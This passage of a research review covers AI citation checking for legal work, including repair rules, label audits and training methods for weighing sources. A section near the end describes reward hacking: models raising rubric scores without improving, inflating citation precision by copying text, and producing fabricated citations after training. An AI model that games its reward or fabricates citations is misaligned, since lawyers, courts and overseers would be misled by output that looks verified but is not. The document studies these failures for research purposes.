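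5. It applies a fixed repair rule.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Keep the claim |
| Only a neighbouring page supports it | Correct the page number |
| None of these pages supports it | Remove the claim |
| The text and image flatly contradict each other, or the system reaches no verdict | Keep the claim and flag it |

A system can use the neighbouring pages to suggest a correction, but the original citation is still wrong. This matters in law because Verma's tests showed that models often accept a citation to the wrong page of the right case.

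The researchers tested the system on 928 citations to scanned forms, letters and reports, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Repair raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to between 87 and 90%, and kept about 92% of the correct claims. Page images helped most in recognizing good citations. Gemini accepted 90% of these when given the page image, but at most 73% when given only the text, because OCR can miss table cells, signatures and stamps.

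Splitting claims into smaller facts made the checks 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate. A claim failed if any of its facts failed, so errors on individual facts added up.

The improvement from 34.3% is large partly because the researchers planted errors in about two-thirds of the citations. In a brief with 90 good citations and 10 bad ones, a system with the same rates would catch nine or ten of the bad citations but lose about seven correct claims. A lawyer would probably prefer to review proposed removals, and Qian and colleagues recommend human review when the stakes are high.

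The repair rule also deletes some true claims that merely cite the wrong page. The correct page was within two pages of the cited one for 69% of wrong-page citations, and the system found the exact page for 68 to 73% of those, so it fully repaired only about half of all wrong-page citations. When the correct page was further away, the rule removed the claim. Searching the whole document before deleting a claim would improve the rule for legal opinions, where a pinpoint may be off by many pages.

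### How bad labels reversed the ranking

Qian and colleagues also collected 2,468 apparent errors that models had made and no one had planted. A program had labelled each an error because the cited page was not on a list of pages containing the answer. Two people then read all 914 items whose label at least one checker had disputed, without seeing the labels or the checkers' verdicts, and a sample of 50 from the rest. Afterwards, 1,909 items still counted as errors and 450 turned out to be good citations. The readers disagreed about the other 109, which the researchers left out.

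The audit changed which checker looked better. These are the results for Gemini, with agreement with the original labels calculated from the first two columns:

| Evidence | Real errors caught | Good citations flagged | Agreement with original labels | Accuracy after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 98% | 6% | 80% | 97% |
| Text only | 99.7% | 44% | 89% | 91% |

The program had labelled every item an error, so the text-only checker was marked correct whenever it wrongly flagged a good citation, and the better checker was marked wrong for accepting the same citations. Any test that builds its answer key automatically could have this problem, and checking a few dozen labels by hand may not reveal it if the sample misses the disputed items.

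### When the right authority is missing

A checker can only approve or reject the sources it receives. If the search missed the controlling case, a good system should report that it hasn't found enough, but the models in Demir's test often chose the nearest substitute. One item left out the correct holding for a passage stating that a court should not invent a fairer remedy in hindsight. All six models that generate text chose another case's holding about claims and remedies that came too late. Three of the four decision models, which return a probability for each option, correctly answered "none".

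Those probabilities let a user decide how cautious the system should be. They also make it cheap to get a second opinion. Demir tried accepting an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and sending everything else to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Demir compares such policies with

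cost = *k* × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where *k* is how many unnecessary reviews are as bad as one wrong citation. For every 100 items:

| | Gemini alone | Gemini with a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| *k* = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |

The second opinion is worthwhile if a wrong citation is even slightly worse than an unnecessary review, as it surely is in a court filing. But the reviewer's workload would be higher than these figures show, because when no correct holding was available and the system sent the item to a person, Demir counted that as a correct answer, not as a review.

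The correct holding was also missing from 31% of the items by design, and a real search could miss it more or less often. Demir points out that authority can be missing in other ways, such as when the only case found has been overruled or comes from the wrong jurisdiction. A system would need the earlier metadata steps to detect these problems.

### Cost and access

Extra checks use more computing, but some are very cheap. In Demir's main test, Pplx-decider cost about one cent per thousand questions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 66 cents. AtomCite cost two to three times as much as checking the text alone. Legal-R1 used about twice as many tokens per question as an untrained model with ordinary search. The Princeton agent was slower. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check one short excerpt.

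Access to legal data is often the harder problem. The main American citators are commercial products, and without one a tool may have no reliable record of which cases are still good law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people too poor to hire their own. The tool searches earlier briefs, internal documents and public directives, which include alerts about overturned cases. Its designers decided against searching case law directly because they could not tell which opinions were no longer good law. They cite an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions.

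Free sources can fill some of the gap. Bacellar assembled the Supreme Court pairs from a Cornell University website and a Wikipedia list of overruled decisions. Such lists help with famous overrulings, but a lawyer won't learn from them that a state appeals court has limited one of its own precedents, or that Congress has superseded a case like *Ledbetter*.

Missing page numbers can also make a correct answer less useful. Liu and colleagues describe an Ohio case in which a federal court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pinpoint page numbers. A tool that relies on a free database might find the right passage but be unable to give the page number the court requires. Free databases are also incomplete, so the tool should record a failed lookup only as "could not check".

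Liu and colleagues recommend better public access to citation and page data, which would make it much easier to confirm that a case exists and that a quotation is on the cited page. Checking whether the case remains good law would still require a citator.

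## Can training teach a model to weigh and check sources?

Training can make a model's citations more reliable and make the model less likely to accept whatever it reads. But the published experiments mostly reward models for citing sources that support their claims. None appears to have trained a model to rank legal sources for a particular court, and there are good reasons to keep much of that ranking outside the model.

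### Source labels in training text

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. The simplest way to teach it about sources is to put each document's web address in front of the text. This needs no new data, because the programs that collect web pages already record the addresses. The model is still trained only to predict text, not to trust good sources, but it can learn how text differs between addresses.

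*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and left the addresses out of the last 10% of training so that the models would also work without them. The models learned faster, and tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This grouping is useful but far from teaching a model which documents to trust. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while labels that rated each document's educational quality made no noticeable difference.

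An older experiment came closer to testing trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up aliases and fine-tuned a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did. They then fine-tuned the model on new definitions without questions, and it learned more from those with the reliable tag.

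The effect was small but grew with model size. In one test, the model absorbed definitions with a completely unfamiliar tag even better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

This kind of training rewards a model for trusting sources that agree with the rest of its training data. That suits science better than law, where an overruled case like *Chevron* may still agree with most of the data.

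### Examples with conflicting sources

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples in which sources disagree. Each example combines a question whose answer is known with right and wrong statements from different sources, and the training rewards the model for giving the right answer. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) was an early attempt to teach models to consider a document's credibility.

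*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study. It tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics. Each question came in 13 versions. One had no outside statement, four had a right or wrong statement from either a user or a document, and eight had one from each, in both orders.

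The two most important measures are resistance, which is how often a model keeps its right answer when a source contradicts it, and acceptance, which is how often it gives up a wrong answer when a source supplies the right one. Li and colleagues called a model "impressionable" if its acceptance was at least 50% and its resistance was below 50%. Between 67% and 96% of the models were impressionable, depending on the questions and the type of source. Average acceptance was 78 to 90%, and average resistance was 31 to 41%.

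Most models also relied more on documents than on users, and the training that turns a raw model into an assistant strengthened this preference. The preference nearly vanished when the statements included details from the question, so models gave less weight to a claim's source when the claim was well written.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters. One version of the training used only plain questions, and the other mixed all 13 versions. These are the percentages:

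| Model and training | Resistance | Acceptance | Accuracy with right statements | Accuracy with wrong statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 25 | 86 | 94 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, plain questions | 38 | 79 | 90 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B, mixed | 59 | 65 | 86 | 44 |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 18 | 92 | 97 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B, plain questions | 31 | 88 | 97 | 21 |
| Qwen3 8B, mixed | 67 | 65 | 90 | 52 |

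Resistance and acceptance add up to 100 for a model that can't tell right statements from wrong ones. A model that accepted every statement would have 0% resistance and 100% acceptance, and one that ignored every statement would have the reverse. Mixed training raised Qwen3's total from 110 to 132 and Llama's from 111 to 124, so it did more than make the models reject statements more often. But training on plain questions alone raised the totals to 119 and 117, which suggests that part of the gain came from better subject knowledge.

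The models' acceptance of corrections fell from 92% to 65%, so Li and colleagues are generous in describing them as still highly willing to accept corrections. By their figures, the original Qwen3 would still be more accurate than the retrained one wherever outside statements are right more than about 85% of the time. A database of official legal texts is probably that reliable, but the open web may not be.

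The statements also came with little or no evidence, so a model could judge them only by working out the answer itself. The study therefore measures when models rely on their own knowledge. It is weaker evidence about whether they can assess a source on a question they can't answer alone, as is usually the case in legal research.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

A pair of examples that differ in only one respect can teach a model what should change its answer. Preference training compares two answers to the same prompt and makes the model more likely to give the better one.

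To teach a model to weigh authority, a developer could write two prompts for the judge in Chicago with the same opinion on disability and commuting, changing only the court that issued it. The preferred answer is that the judge must follow the opinion if the Seventh Circuit wrote it, and may follow it if the Ninth Circuit did. Because the opinion's wording is identical in both prompts, the model can't use it to tell which answer is preferred.

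Data for training a model to check whether a source supports a claim could come from deliberate edits. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, list 19 ways to alter a claim so that its source no longer supports it, such as swapping cause and effect, generalizing a specific finding too far, or changing one key detail. They used these edits to test checkers, but the edits could also produce training pairs.

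Pairs built this way can fail to teach a model to check sources. One of the spoiled claims describes a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, as a finite sum, and cites a textbook page that calls it infinite. A model that knows some calculus can reject the claim without opening the page. It would be better to keep the claim true and remove the supporting sentence from the source. Verma's citations to the wrong page of the right case already have this form.

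In related work, *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to write an answer with citations, classify its own citation errors and then correct them. The model earns separate rewards for naming the right type of error, for the quality of its answer and citations, and for improving on its first attempt. No one seems to have tested training on pairs that vary only the legal authority.

### Rewarding supported citations

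In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The training data can be questions without example answers, but the method needs a reliable way to score the answers the model produces.

The idea of training models to weigh and check sources is several years old. WebGPT learned from people's preferences between answers with citations, as Leung and colleagues recount. Menick and colleagues (2022) replaced the people with a model that judged whether each quotation supported its claim. Self-RAG (2024) trained a model to mark its own citations as supported or unsupported as it wrote.

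The most detailed recent results come from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*. They started with Qwen3 8B and fine-tuned it on about 16,000 worked examples, most of them searches by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning on about 9,000 research questions. The main reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to each question, which the system kept updating as the model improved. A second reward covered citations:

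citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the model had really retrieved

claim score = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*)

An LLM judge sets *r* to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It sets *p* to 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge classifies it as not needing one, and 0 otherwise.

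The formula gives more credit for partial support than it appears to. A partly supported claim with a relevant source scores 2 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, so an answer in which every claim has only partial support can score 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.8 out of 1.

These are the citation scores on ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark for scientific research tools:

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
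| Qwen3 8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after supervised training | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 |

This is a large gain for a small model, and it put DR Tulu well ahead of OpenAI's much more expensive product on this measure. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched that reward off after step 650 of their main run. In a separate comparison, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the reward, and the overall benchmark scores were 86.4 with it and 86.7 without it. Both runs started from a model that had already trained with the reward, so its early contribution is unknown.

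Other projects reward something slightly different from support:

- *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, but its instructions to the judge count a claim as fully supported if the source supports "most information" in it. A sentence that changed "may" to "must" could pass.
- *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model earns nothing for a different paper that supports the passage equally well.
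- Pang and colleagues trained the search planner in their Chinese legal system with a weight of 1.00 on the final answer and 0.32 on whether the retrieved evidence supports the reference answer. Smaller weights go to the quality of the searches. Court rank affects how the system orders cases, but the planner earns no reward for it. Supervised training raised their average score from 54.7 to 60.0, and reinforcement learning added only 0.3.

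### A reward for a legal answer

Suppose a developer wants to reward correctness, support and authority together:

reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × support + 0.2 × authority

Suppose the question is the one about disability and commuting, for the judge in Chicago, and the Seventh Circuit has held that an employer must consider changing the employee's hours. The answer scores 1 for authority if it cites a court whose rulings bind the judge.

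| Answer | Correctness | Support | Authority | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the holding and cites the Seventh Circuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| States the same rule but cites only the Ninth Circuit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| States that disability law can require employers to make adjustments, and cites a famous Supreme Court case | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| States that the employer must always change the hours, and cites the Seventh Circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

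The vague answer with the famous case is true, well supported and nearly useless to the judge. Yet it may be the best strategy for an uncertain model. If the model tries to state the exact holding, gets it right with probability *q* and otherwise overstates it, its expected reward is

*q* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*)

This exceeds 0.75 only if *q* is above about 0.69. A model that would be right 60% of the time would average 0.68 by trying, so training would push it towards vagueness.

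The developer could give the vague answer no marks for correctness, because it doesn't answer the question, and none for authority, because the famous case doesn't address commuting. Its reward would fall to 0.30, and trying to answer the question would earn a higher reward on average whenever *q* is above 0.125. That threshold is too low, because a model that is wrong four times in five should admit that it doesn't know. A penalty for misstating the law would raise it again. The reward weights in effect set how sure a model should be before it commits to an answer, and a law firm and a search engine may want different thresholds.

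### Raising the score without improving

Training with a weak judge can lead to reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing better at the task the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS 120B as the judge. With GPT-4o mini, the training score kept rising, but performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS 120B, benchmark performance was still improving at the end of training.

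A better judge doesn't help if the criteria are lopsided. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes another result from Mahmoud and colleagues, in which about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for including something. Training made answers more complete but also longer and less accurate. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78%.

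Neither result involved citations. Shao and colleagues say that models can inflate citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word. They have rubrics that can penalise this, but they don't report how often it happens.

Fabricated citations are a more disputed case. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in raw models to 56.7% in models with later training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but not in the raw ones, and asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect. A simple scoring model using only surface features rated the trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

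A model that has learned to hack its reward would produce more references on request, including false ones, but so would a model that has merely learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation, and that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

A model trained with the legal reward above could retreat to landmark cases or make vaguer claims, but the published training studies don't report either. Citing too little is also only a possibility, which Leung and colleagues raise because judges can be too strict. They tested eight models as judges on 624 citations in one long report. The judges rejected about 86% of the subtlest edits and nearly all of the obvious ones, but they also rejected 18 to 47% of the good citations. A model that often loses marks for good citations may learn to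 hedge or leave them out. GPT-OSS 120B, the strong judge in the medical training, rejected the most good citations here, so a developer can't assume that a judge that works for one task will work for another. Price didn't predict how well a judge performed either, although the most expensive cost 49 times as much as the cheapest.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends using fixed checks wherever possible, showing the judge only what it needs, and keeping the scores distinct when combining them. This suits legal citations well because fixed checks can cover the quotation and the court, so a fallible judge only has to decide whether the source supports the claim. Developers could also look for the judge's weaknesses in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to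 study how models learn to exploit them. A bias towards Supreme Court citations would be a natural one to plant.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers' published specifications for model behaviour give only general guidance on sources. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use judgement about what it reads. For example, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. In law, that aim works only if the model's confidence concerns what the law is, rather than which court argued better.

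OpenAI's Model Spec uses "authority" in another sense. Instructions inside quoted text, files or tool results have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. This protects against instructions in a web page that could take control of the model, but it doesn't help the model judge whether the page is accurate or legally binding. Neither company explains in these documents how to rank courts or clinical studies.

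### Should the ranking be in the model or in external data?

No published test shows whether a ranking learned for one legal system carries over to another. It may not, because a model trained on questions from Chicago might learn that the Seventh Circuit outranks the Ninth, which would be wrong in San Francisco. Training on many courts could teach a general procedure for ranking sources, but the model would still need the facts about each court. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they built their system closely around Chinese law and leave other jurisdictions to future work.

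Changes in the law are a clearer problem. When Pang and colleagues asked their fine-tuned model for Article 14 of China's consumer protection law without letting it search, it gave an older version that lacked the clause on protecting personal information. Their system gave the current text when it could search. A learned ranking can go out of date in the same way, and correcting it requires retraining the model and checking that nothing else has changed. An editor can correct a database entry the same day, and a lawyer who doubts it can look it up.

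Another option is to estimate each document's credibility from how well it agrees with the others, as *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does. This needs no labels and can work when errors are scattered and independent. But it would ignore which opinions are binding, and it could count copies as independent agreement.

Even when a tool has access to a good citator, the model has to accept the citator's record when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Suppose developers trained a model before the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, and taught it to resist outside statements that contradict what it has learned, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The model might then reject a correct entry about the overruling.

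The most promising approach is probably to train the model to follow a procedure and have it look up the facts. It would learn to establish which court will decide the case and on what date, look up each source's status, and read the cited page before relying on it. Some of the training data could come from invented legal systems. If every example had a new set of courts and a new table showing which courts bind which others, memorised rankings would not help, and the model could earn its reward only by using the table.
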